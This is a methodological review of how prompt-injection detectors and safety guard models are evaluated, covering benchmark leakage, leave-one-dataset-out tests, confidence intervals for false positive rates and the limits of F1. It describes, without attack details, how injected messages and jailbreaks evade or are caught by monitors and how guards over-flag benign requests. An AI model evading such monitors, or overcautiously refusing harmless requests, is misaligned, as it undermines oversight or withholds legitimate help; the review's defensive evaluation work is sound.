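Agent benchmarks are especially prone to this problem because realistic tasks take work to write. AgentDojo and a newer suite, AgentDyn, together have 146 hand-written user tasks for seven agents, such as a banking agent and a shopping agent. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) judged these tasks enough to measure how often attacks succeed but too few to teach a classifier what normal behaviour looks like. Only 126 of their recorded runs of these tasks are benign.

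A language model proposed more tasks, and each was checked by having the agent carry it out. This gave 757 new tasks, and 3,734 paraphrases were then added. The resulting collection has 3,299 benign runs and 2,081 successful attacks.

They tested their defence on this collection with five-fold cross-validation. They split the data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. They kept all paraphrases of a task in the same part. Otherwise, as Sequeira and Iqbal explain, the system could train on one wording of a task and be tested on another, which would inflate the score.

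The defence learns what is normal from benign runs. One version uses rules about which tools normally follow one another and where their inputs come from, along with a list of recipients, account numbers and similar values that occurred in benign runs. Sequeira and Iqbal tested this version both on unseen runs and on the runs it had learned from, so their results show how much its performance depends on having seen a run before.

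| Test runs | Benign runs blocked | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tasks, unseen runs | 10.7% | 95.3% |
| Generated tasks, familiar runs | 0.2% | 94.4% |
| Hand-written tasks, unseen runs | 12.9% | 93.2% |
| Hand-written tasks, familiar runs | 4.9% | 94.3% |

On the generated tasks, the FPR was about fifty times lower on familiar runs than on unseen ones, but the share of attacks blocked hardly changed, so an evaluator who looked only at recall would have missed the leak. The figures in the paper's abstract, 95.1% of benign runs allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked, come from familiar runs. Sequeira and Iqbal included this test to compare fairly with two rival defences, whose policy writers can see the whole benchmark. The results on unseen runs are a better guide to performance on new tasks.

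Some familiarity remained even with paraphrases kept together. A second version of the defence, which uses a trained classifier instead of rules, blocked 3.6% of unseen benign runs in cross-validation on the generated tasks. When Sequeira and Iqbal trained it on all the generated tasks and tested it on the hand-written ones, it blocked 35.6%. For the rule-based version, the rate rose from 10.7% to 20.9%.

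Most of the generated prompts state at least one detail such as an account number, whereas the hand-written prompts usually require the agent to read such details from a file. The hand-written tasks are therefore different in kind as well as new, so the increase reflects more than memorisation. It still shows that 757 tasks from one generator can share a pattern that cross-validation among them will not reveal.

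Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) measured such a leak in their own benchmark, AgentDrift. It contains 12,536 synthetic agent runs, including 1,500 hard negatives and 1,500 runs in which the agent resists an injection. Each run has a "world", a record of the user's name, employer and contacts. The default split assigns runs to training, validation and test sets at random within each category and field of work. As a result, every task template and almost every world occurs in all three sets.

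Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested how well a run's world alone predicts its category. Their lookup ignores what happens in the run, finds the same world in the training data and predicts that world's most common category. It identified successful attacks with 86.1% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for always guessing the more common answer. In banking, web, coding and medical tasks, the lookup scored between 93% and 98%, because the generation process had tied most worlds to a single category. In email, where every world occurs in every category, it scored 48%.

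The text also repeats certain details. Three quarters of the hard negatives mention $5,000, and about as many mention an audit address at the user's own company. A classifier could do well on the hard negatives just by learning to label text containing "$5,000" as harmless. In the attacks, 29% of the injected messages contain an address at one fictitious domain. Pinjari and Saint-Germain trace these repetitions to the single worked example in each set of instructions for the generator. They recommend masking amounts and addresses in the test, and either replacing names with placeholders or keeping each world on one side of the split.

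They also provide a task-disjoint split, in which each task template occurs in only one of the three sets. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) used this split to train and test DriftNet, a small detector that reads a complete run. It reached an F1 of 0.983 and flagged 8 of 525 ordinary benign runs, 6 of 204 hard negatives, and none of the 218 runs in which the agent had resisted an injection.

The split by task still left the same worlds on both sides, and the lookup scored 86.9% on it. DriftNet reads the raw text, including names, so it could have used the same clue. This probably does not explain most of its success, because its F1 was 0.990 on email tasks, where the world reveals nothing about the category, and lower on banking, coding and web tasks. DriftNet may still rely on the writing style of Llama 3.3 70B, and neither split can test for this because that model generated every run.

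The DriftNet study also handled tuning carefully. Pinjari and Saint-Germain compared 20 configurations on the validation set, chose the best, and ran it once on the test set. Its F1 was 0.993 on the validation set and 0.983 on the test set. The test score is more trustworthy because it was not used to choose the configuration.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin tested how far detectors depend on the source of their examples, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 examples in total, 47% of them malicious. The main detector is a linear probe on the 4,096 activations of Llama 3.1 8B's last layer. A probe of this size can fit only half of all possible labellings of 8,192 examples, so it cannot store an arbitrary label for each of the 105,000. Any memorisation must therefore rely on something that many examples share.

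In five-fold cross-validation, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996. Each test part contained new examples, but from the same datasets as the training parts. Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO), training the probe on all datasets but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. This took 17 rounds, because Fomin merged two datasets that use the same password game. The AUROC over all the left-out examples was 0.912. The probability that a random benign example outscores a random malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

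The drop occurred with more than one language model. It was 8.0 points for probes on Gemma 3 27B, 15.4 points for Qwen 3.5 4B and 16.5 points for Qwen 3.5 2B.

Six of the datasets come with official test sets, and Fomin compared accuracy on those with accuracy under LODO. The two accuracy figures for each dataset come from different samples of it.

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
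|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The Enron row matters most for benign examples. The Enron examples are business emails, all labelled benign, so every error is a false positive. The probe flagged 0.8% of them when other Enron emails were in its training data and 17.4% when none were. One likely reason is that, without Enron, many of the emails left in the training data contain attacks, so the probe associates the email format with attacks. On the other benign datasets, the FPR under LODO ranged from 0.4% for Dolly-15K to 7.6% for a collection of varied prompts, so an average over all five would understate the FPR on email.

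Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious examples and five contain only benign ones. In these datasets, any feature that helps identify the source also helps predict the label. A probe that recognises the format of LLMail, a collection of email attacks, can label every example in it correctly without having learned to detect attacks.

An example's source was easy to recognise. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset each example came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. This classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. Its accuracy was 89.1% on the raw activations that the main probe used.

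Single-class datasets do not explain the whole gap. The average gap was still 12.5 points across five of the six mixed datasets, where the source alone does not settle the label. This average excludes the sixth, which is 95% malicious. Showing that a dataset can be identified also does not prove that the main probe identifies it.

To look for signs of it, Fomin examined a probe trained on the autoencoder's features and asked how each feature's weight changed when a dataset was missing. The retention of feature j is

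r_j = the minimum over datasets i of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

A value near 1 means that the feature keeps its importance whichever dataset is missing. A value near 0 means that its importance depends on one dataset, and a negative value means that without that dataset the feature counts towards the opposite class. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin calls these shortcuts. A cut-off of 0.3 would make the share 14%, and one of 0.7 would make it 56%. Deleting the 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

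Seven attempts to close the gap failed. The first six in the table used Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attempted fix | Change in LODO accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise the probe when a second classifier can identify the dataset | +0.4, unstable between runs |
| Remove the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight examples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
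| Weight them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign examples | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| Delete 22 shortcut features (Gemma 3 27B) | +0.7 |

The most informative failed attempt was removing the directions that identify a dataset. Accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail but fell by 34 on InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool outputs. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. So the directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, which would make it hard to remove one kind of information without losing the other.

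Poor LODO results can also reflect missing coverage rather than memorisation, because leaving out a dataset can remove the only examples of a certain attack. The AUROC of 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. If their scores are on different scales, pooling lowers the AUROC even when each probe ranks its own examples well. The accuracy figures for single datasets avoid the pooling but depend on a fixed threshold of 0.5.

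### Tests on newly written prompts

Nobody outside the company can retrain a commercial classifier with a dataset left out, and even for open models the training data are often unknown. Evaluators can instead write new prompts and compare the results with those on public ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) did this for a group of open guard models. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the 1,300 public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the 145 new ones. Every other guard also did worse on the new prompts.

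The two sets differ in more than novelty. About 500 of the public prompts are benign, while 135 of the 145 new ones are harmful. A guard that rarely flags anything will therefore score much better on the public set, even if it has memorised nothing. The published totals allow a rough separation of the two classes:

| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts |
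|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The results are given as ranges because the number of new benign prompts each guard passed, out of ten, cannot be worked out from the totals. Llama Guard's recall hardly changed, so the mix of harmful and benign prompts explains its 26-point fall in accuracy. Qwen3Guard's recall fell sharply, so its drop in accuracy cannot be put down to the mix.

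The new prompts are also subtler. Public prompts tend to state their purpose openly, for example by asking for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. In one of the new prompts, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the vendor database, which an honest vendor might also ask. Young wrote the new prompts to test such professional disguises, and acknowledges that they may be biased towards attacks expected to succeed. The collapse is consistent with memorised benchmarks, with a guard that responds mainly to open statements of harm, or with both. Young says the study cannot prove that the training data was contaminated.

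Two guards with small gaps, Granite Guardian 3.2-5B and Llama Guard 3-1B, also wrongly flagged about 35% of the benign prompts. Over-flagging raises accuracy on a set that is 93% harmful, so a small gap is weak evidence that a guard generalises well. The new set has only ten benign prompts, so it provides almost no evidence about whether a guard has memorised benign examples.

Neves and colleagues report an even steeper fall in F1 for the injection detector ProtectAI v2, from 1.000 on their own 50 prompts to 0.000 on the 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. They acknowledge that their prompts may overlap with public attack patterns, and they take the fall as evidence of memorisation.

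A simpler explanation is that ProtectAI v2 was never meant to catch JailbreakBench's harmful prompts. It is designed to detect prompt injections, and these prompts are direct requests for harmful things, with no attempt to override instructions. Fomin found that the same detector flagged 0% of plain harmful requests but 74% of jailbreaks and 100% of attempts to extract a password.

The figure of 0.000 is also inconsistent with how Neves and colleagues describe the comparison. They say the scores are the best over all thresholds, but a threshold low enough to flag everything would already give 0.667, so the zero must come from a fixed threshold. The detector's AUROC of 0.600 on the same prompts suggests that its scores contain a little information about harm.

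### Five checks and what they miss

The checks below run roughly from cheap to expensive, and each catches something that the earlier ones let through.

**Removing duplicates.** An evaluator first deletes identical strings, ignoring spacing and capital letters, and then compares the remaining texts by embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Pairs above a chosen similarity are probably versions of the same prompt. Exact matching misses texts built from the same template. In AgentDrift, 88% of the tool outputs in hard negatives are unique strings, even though the same $5,000 figure recurs. But deleting every similar pair would remove the most useful hard negatives, because a harmful prompt and its benign twin can differ by only a word or two. It is safer to keep both and put them on the same side of the train/test split.

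In a **split by group**, all paraphrases of a request, all examples from a template and all runs with the same user should go on the same side. This prevents leakage only through groups the evaluator has thought of, as the worlds in AgentDrift's task-disjoint split show. It also requires records of how each example was produced, which public datasets often lack.

In a random-label control, the evaluator shuffles the training labels and retrains the classifier. If the classifier still fits nearly all the shuffled labels, it can memorise a set of that size, as Cover's theorem predicts for a small probe.

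A variant gives all the examples from each template or dataset the same randomly chosen label, so the labels no longer depend on harm, and then splits the examples at random into training and test sets. If the classifier still does better on the test set than it would by always guessing the more common label, it must be recognising the groups. Both versions show what a classifier can do, but it may behave differently when it can learn a better rule from the true labels.

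A bag-of-words baseline is a simple model that uses only how often each word occurs. If it scores almost as well as the classifier under test, vocabulary is enough to solve the benchmark, and a high score is little evidence of understanding. A poor baseline score is less reassuring than it seems, because a baseline can detect only the clues its features capture. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested six surface features, such as the number of steps and of suspicious keywords, which gave an accuracy of about 73% on the default split. They concluded that the benchmark requires a model that follows the sequence of actions, but their own lookup of worlds scored 86% without using the actions.

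**Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing** detects a classifier's reliance on clues in format and style that nobody has thought to group. It works less well when the datasets are similar. With Dolly-15K left out, the training data still contain other collections of everyday instructions, including some of the duplicates that Fomin found. A left-out benign prompt may therefore still be in the training data, and the FPR of 0.4% on Dolly-15K may be too low.

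Leaving out a whole category of datasets is a stricter test. When Fomin removed all five benign datasets from training, leaving only the benign examples in the mixed datasets, the FPR on those five rose from 5.8% to 9.5%. Neither method covers attackers who adapt to the classifier, and both require training the classifier many times.

**Write fresh benign prompts.** This is the only one of the five that works on a finished product with unknown training data. The new prompts should follow the same specification as the old ones, with the same subjects, lengths and formats, and people who have not seen the classifier's results should check the labels. Even so, the new set may be harder by chance. A reference classifier that cannot have trained on either set helps to correct for this:

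excess = (new FPR − old FPR) for the classifier − (new FPR − old FPR) for the reference

Suppose a guard flags 2% of the old prompts and 12% of the new ones, while the reference flags 10% and 13%. The reference's rise suggests that the new prompts are harder by 3 points, so the guard's 10-point rise includes an excess of 7 points. The correction is rough, because the new prompts may not be harder for both classifiers by the same amount.

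Fresh prompts reflect the habits of whoever wrote them, so several writers are better than one. If a language model writes them, it should be a different model from the one that wrote the classifier's training data. The prompts are no longer fresh once developers start tuning against them.

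## How many benign examples a benchmark needs

A classifier that has memorised nothing can still do well by luck on a small test, because the number of benign examples limits how precisely the FPR can be estimated. Adding examples makes the estimate more precise but does not correct for memorisation. A million prompts that resemble the training data would give a very precise estimate of the FPR on familiar text, but the FPR on unfamiliar text could be different.

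### What a count of false positives can establish

Suppose an evaluator draws n benign prompts at random and independently of one another. The number that the classifier flags then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. A 95% confidence interval is a range worked out from that number by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of such tests. The textbook version, where p is the observed FPR, is

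p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a classifier that flags 50 of 1,000 benign prompts, this gives an FPR between 3.6% and 6.4%.

The formula breaks down when the classifier flags nothing. Then p is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the test had proved that false positives never happen. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found the textbook intervals too narrow in general. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which stays sensible near zero:

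[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran similar simulations for evaluations with 15 to 100 items and also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results. Both studies advise against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test data. It has the same weakness when there are zero errors, because resampling 100 correct answers always produces 100 correct answers.

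For a test without any false positives there is also an exact upper bound. If the true FPR is f, the probability of seeing no false positives in n independent prompts is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for f gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Independent benign prompts, none flagged | Upper bound on the FPR | A set of this size |
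|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Young's newly written benign prompts |
| 113 | 2.6% | One of the three parts of NotInject |
| 250 | 1.2% | The safe half of XSTest |
| 339 | 0.9% | All of NotInject |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | |
| 5,990 | 0.05% | |

The bound for all of NotInject may be too low because the 339 sentences are not fully independent, since Li and Liu used the same 113 trigger words in all three parts. DriftNet had no false positives on 218 runs in which the agent resisted an injection, but that result is compatible with an FPR of up to 1.4%, even if those runs were independent.

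These sizes are minimums, since a single false positive raises the bound. A classifier with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing no false positives on 2,995 prompts. To show that such a classifier stays below 0.1%, an evaluator should plan for a larger set that allows for a few false positives.

An error-free result on a small set is also weak evidence about rare errors. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a language model with a given rate of harmful replies would pass a test without producing one. The same calculation applies to false positives. At a true rate of 0.1%, a test of 250 prompts would produce no errors 78% of the time.

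Most evaluators want an estimate of the FPR as well as a limit. To estimate a rate p to within w, they need about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/w² independent prompts. Estimating a 1% rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 prompts.

Measuring a lower false positive rate takes more benign examples, because the relative precision of the estimate depends on how many false positives turn up. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) gives a planning rule of n ≈ 4/(r²p), where n is the number of benign examples, p is the false positive rate and r is the acceptable error as a fraction of that rate. This amounts to collecting 64 false positives for a margin of 25%, or 400 for a margin of 10%.

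| FPR to estimate | Prompts for a margin of ±50% | ±25% | ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4 million |

At very low target rates, a measured FPR close to the target can be weak evidence that the true rate is also close. In Berlin's test on credit card transactions, a fraud detector with a target FPR of 0.01% flagged 13 of 139,315 legitimate transactions, or 0.0093%. The 95% interval runs from 0.0050% to 0.0160%, so the true rate could be as low as half the target or as high as 1.6 times the target.

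Comparing two classifiers takes more benign prompts than showing that one of them stays under a limit. Kaur calculates that a study testing each classifier on a separate sample needs about 3,700 prompts per classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false positive rate from 1% to 0.5%. Running both classifiers on the same prompts usually reduces this number, because they tend to misclassify the same ones.

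### Why repeated templates count for less

These figures assume independent prompts. If a classifier flags one version of a template, it will probably flag other versions too, so each additional version adds less information than a new prompt would. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results are within a group of related prompts, such as versions of one template. It is 0 when two results from the same group are no more alike than any other two, and 1 when the classifier gives every example in a group the same result.

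The loss of precision follows from adding up variances. Take a group of m results, each with variance σ². Their sum has m variance terms, plus m(m − 1) covariance terms of ρσ² each. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the group's average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent examples that would provide the same precision.

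If an agent benchmark has 4,000 benign runs, 40 for each of 100 tasks, and a within-task correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.5 = 20.5 and the effective sample size is about 195. Running each task 1,000 times would still leave the effective sample size below 200, which is what 200 different tasks would give with one run each.

Real agent datasets can also contain many records from few tasks. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) tested probes on 4,147 records of agent steps from 96 AgentDojo tasks. It calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, which keeps related records together, and it lists the small number of tasks as a limitation.

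Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a model's score varies between draws of school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals for the second design contained the true score only about half the time.

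The correlation within templates, ρ, was 0.74 in that experiment. At that level, going from five to ten problems per template reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%. Software tasks from the same code repository had a much lower correlation, typically below 0.04. ρ also varied between AI systems on the same tasks, so an evaluator cannot simply reuse a value from another benchmark. Qiu suggests estimating it from earlier results, or from a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources.

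When a benchmark has many groups, evaluators can use clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlations from the test results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied them to a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, and they were three times as large as the ordinary standard errors. Removing about eight ninths of the questions would reduce precision by the same amount.

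Methods of this kind become unreliable when there are few groups. In Qiu's experiment with ten templates, resampling whole templates gave intervals that covered the true score 85% of the time. For software tasks from a single repository, coverage was zero because there was no second repository to compare with. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that includes the groups, which was the only method in their simulations that gave correct coverage for small grouped datasets.

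If a grouped test has no false positives, its results contain no information about ρ. Kaur also warns against putting an effective sample size into an exact formula that requires a whole number of independent trials. Counting tasks is safer. If none of 100 independently chosen tasks produced a false positive in any of its 40 runs, the zero-error bound is 3.0% of tasks. The FPR per run can't be higher than the share of tasks with at least one false positive, so 3.0% is a valid bound for it too. Treating the 4,000 runs as independent would have given a bound of 0.07%.

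*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an extreme case from a project to sort patients' messages by urgency. The test set had 17,942 rows, but a program had generated them all from nine sentences by varying greetings, times and closing phrases. If a classifier treats all versions of a sentence alike, a perfect score on this set is compatible with an error rate of up to 28%. Counting rows instead of sentences would put that limit at 0.02%. Bayizere's evaluation software counts sentences and gives no verdict on the set.

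### Thresholds set on few benign scores

Sampling error also affects the choice of threshold. A developer who wants an FPR of 1% and has 1,000 benign scores can set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. The FPR on those 1,000 prompts is then 1% by construction, but the FPR on new prompts depends on how high the tenth-highest score happened to be in that sample.

The distribution of this error is known exactly if the scores are independent and have no ties. Each score can be replaced by the share of all benign traffic that would score higher. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any classifier, and the true FPR is the tenth-smallest of them. *FARE* (2026), a paper on detecting swapped image generators, gives the general result that when the threshold is the r-th highest of m scores, the true FPR follows a Beta(r, m + 1 − r) distribution.

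When a threshold is set from 1,000 benign scores to give a 1% false positive rate (FPR), the true FPR falls between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. For a 0.1% target, the threshold is the highest score, and the range is 0.003% to 0.37%. Even with 50,000 scores, Berlin puts the margin of error at about 28% of the 0.1% target, because only about 50 scores lie above the threshold.

The usual method of setting a threshold also exceeds its target false positive rate about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* by simulating 1,000 datasets and setting a threshold on each for a rate of at most 5%. Cross-validation did not help.

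Their remedy is to choose a stricter threshold, so that the probability of exceeding the FPR limit is at most 5%. With 1,000 scores and a 1% limit, this means using the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. The expected FPR is then about 0.5%, and the classifier will miss more harmful examples. This may be worthwhile for a developer who has promised customers a maximum FPR, but it is unnecessary for one who only needs to be near 1% on average.

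With too few benign scores, even a threshold set at the highest one doesn't give enough confidence that the FPR is below the limit. For n scores, the probability that the FPR exceeds a limit f at this threshold is (1 − f)ⁿ, the same expression as in the zero-error bound. For 95% confidence, a 1% limit therefore needs at least 299 scores and a 0.1% limit at least 2,995. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) gives an example with 150 normal items, where this threshold gives only 78% confidence that the FPR is below 1%.

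The developer cannot tell from the calibration scores whether the threshold's actual FPR is above or below the target, so they need a separate benign test set to measure it. The Beta distribution applies only if future traffic resembles the calibration data.

### Small harmful categories

The sampling error of recall depends on the number of harmful examples in the same way that the sampling error of the FPR depends on the number of benign ones. A large test set can therefore give a good estimate of overall recall, but an estimate too imprecise to be of much use for a category with few harmful examples.

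nokast-secureRAG is a detector for prompt injections in retrieved documents, with three labels: safe, suspicious and malicious instruction. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, tested it on 659 examples and reports an accuracy of 97.4%.

| True label | Test examples | Share labelled correctly | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
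| Malicious instruction | 311 | 99.4% | 97.7% to 99.8% |
| Safe | 342 | 97.4% | 95.1% to 98.6% |
| Suspicious | 6 | 16.7% | 3.0% to 56.4% |

The detector recognised one of the six suspicious examples. Six examples give such a wide confidence interval that the detector might miss nearly all suspicious documents or recognise more than half of them. The five misses, among 659 examples, lower overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. The detector labelled four of the five as malicious, so a system that blocks both suspicious and malicious documents would still have stopped those four.

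Rai calls the recall estimate too noisy to trust. Arawjo's software would not produce an interval for it, because the software does not calculate statistics for fewer than 15 items. An interval of 3% to 56% seems more useful than none, since readers can see how little the test established. Estimating recall to within 10 percentage points could take about 100 suspicious examples.

Rai's label check may have shrunk the suspicious category. A second language model relabelled every example, and Rai excluded from this test those on which the two models disagreed. They disagreed mainly over whether an example was suspicious or belonged under another label, so the filter probably removed many of the ambiguous examples the category is meant to cover. The intervals for the larger categories may also be too narrow, because the synthetic attacks reuse templates.

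Anthropic's false negative rate for auto mode has a similar weakness. The published rate of 17% on 52 dangerous actions corresponds to nine misses, with a Wilson interval of 9% to 30%. The interval for auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4% is much narrower, at 0.3% to 0.5% if the 10,000 tool calls were independent.

### When other improvements are worth more than rows

Large sets of high-quality examples are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention a collection of 510 legal contracts whose labels cost an estimated $2 million, and they expect small expert-made evaluations to become more common. Large, cheap sets tend to be repetitive or badly labelled. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore first ask which uncertainty matters most.

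A few hundred hard negatives are enough to expose a serious fault. If a detector flags 40% of NotInject's 339 sentences, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. Ten times as many sentences would narrow it to less than 2 points, but the detector would still be unusable. But 339 sentences are too few to tell whether a good detector has an FPR of 0.1% or 0.5%.

In a benchmark built from templates, adding new tasks helps more than adding new versions of existing ones. New versions are easier to produce, though, so a benchmark can reach a target number of rows without getting any better. Bayizere's specification called for a million rows, which a program generated in 130 seconds, but the project had only 165 distinct sentences and needed another 2,835 to meet a separate minimum. Bayizere therefore reports the number of distinct sentences beside every result. Miller similarly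 recommends publishing the number of groups along with the number of questions.

Adding more examples does not correct wrong labels. In OR-Bench, mislabelled prompts could raise a classifier's apparent FPR by as much as about 1.8 percentage points, while the sampling error on 80,000 prompts is about 0.1 points. Checking every label would be slow, but evaluators can check just the prompts that a classifier flags. At an FPR of 1%, that means 100 prompts out of 10,000. Evaluators should apply the same standard to every classifier they compare.

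Stratified sampling helps when errors are concentrated in a known part of the traffic. The evaluator divides the traffic into groups, called strata, samples more heavily where errors are likely, and then weights each stratum's FPR by its share of the traffic:

overall FPR = sum of (share of traffic × FPR in the stratum)

Suppose 1% of benign messages concern computer security, and a classifier flags 20% of those but only 0.1% of the rest. Its overall false positive rate is 0.3%. A random sample of 2,000 benign messages would contain about 20 on security. A stratified sample of the same size could have 200 on security and 1,800 on other subjects.

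| Sample of 2,000 messages | Margin for the overall FPR | Margin for the FPR on security |
|---|---|---|
| Random | ±0.24 points | ±18 points |
| Stratified | ±0.15 points | ±5.5 points |

A random sample would need about 4,800 messages to estimate the overall false positive rate as precisely as the stratified sample. The advantage of stratifying depends on knowing each stratum's share of the traffic and guessing correctly where the errors are.

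A stratum with no observed errors still adds uncertainty, although the textbook formula gives it a margin of zero. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which uses stratified sampling to make language model evaluations cheaper, therefore calculates conservative intervals that have a positive width even when all the results in a stratum agree.

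## What an F1 score leaves out

An F1 score alone reveals little about how a classifier treats benign examples, even if the benchmark includes plenty of varied, correctly labelled ones. Classifiers with the same F1 can differ greatly in how often they flag harmless requests. A single classifier's F1 can also fall by more than half when harmful examples make up a smaller share of the benchmark.

### The missing true negatives

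F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

F1 = 2 / [(TP + FP)/TP + (TP + FN)/TP] = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

True negatives, the correctly passed benign examples, do not appear in the F1 formula. In the earlier example with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, the classifier had an F1 of 0.923. If the evaluator adds 99,000 easy benign prompts and the classifier passes them all, its FPR falls from 5% to 0.05%, but its F1 stays at 0.923.

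Benign examples affect F1 only when the classifier flags them. Their effect depends on the number of false positives relative to the number of harmful examples, so 50 false positives lower the score by the same amount whether they come from 100 benign prompts or 100,000.

### What flagging everything scores

A classifier that flags everything has 100% recall, and its precision equals the prevalence, π. Its score is therefore

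F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

A classifier that flags every example has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, the share of examples that are harmful, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). This is 0.667 on a balanced set and 0.947 when 90% of the examples are harmful. If a classifier instead flags a random share q of the examples, its recall is q, its precision is π, and its F1 is 2πq/(π + q), which increases with q. Flagging everything therefore gives the highest F1 that a classifier can expect without reading the examples, and any published F1 should be compared with it.

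*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares models' F1 scores on R-Judge with the score from always answering "unsafe". In this benchmark, a language model reads records of agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. The paper's version has 571 records, 301 of them unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models that gave usable answers scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57.

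For 18 of the models, the paper gives specificity (the share of benign records the model passes, or 1 − FPR) and balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity). Recall and F1 can be calculated from these, and the calculated values are marked "about" in the table.

| Model | Recall | FPR | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 100% | 0.690 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 100% | 96% | about 0.70 | 0.52 |
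| o3-mini | about 55% | 3% | 0.702 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | about 39% | 21% | about 0.49 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 84% | 14% | about 0.85 | 0.85 |

Llama 3.1 8B and o3-mini have nearly the same F1, but Llama flagged almost every safe record and o3-mini flagged almost none. Balanced accuracy separates them clearly. It also puts GPT-4.1 nano above the "unsafe" baseline, whereas F1 puts it well below.

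It is doubtful that Claude 3 Haiku can tell safe records from unsafe ones, although Wang and colleagues say that all five of the low-scoring models can. Its F1 works out at about 0.57. Its balanced accuracy is 0.51, which can't be distinguished from guessing with only 571 records.

The audit also shows how unreliable it can be to compare rankings of only a few models. Across 18 models, specificity on R-Judge had a rank correlation of only +0.02 with performance on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. Among the first seven models, those with high specificity tended to do badly on AgentHarm, which suggested a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful requests. The correlation for those seven was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5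 in either direction. The result for all 18 is also imprecise, since leaving out one company's models could move it to anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

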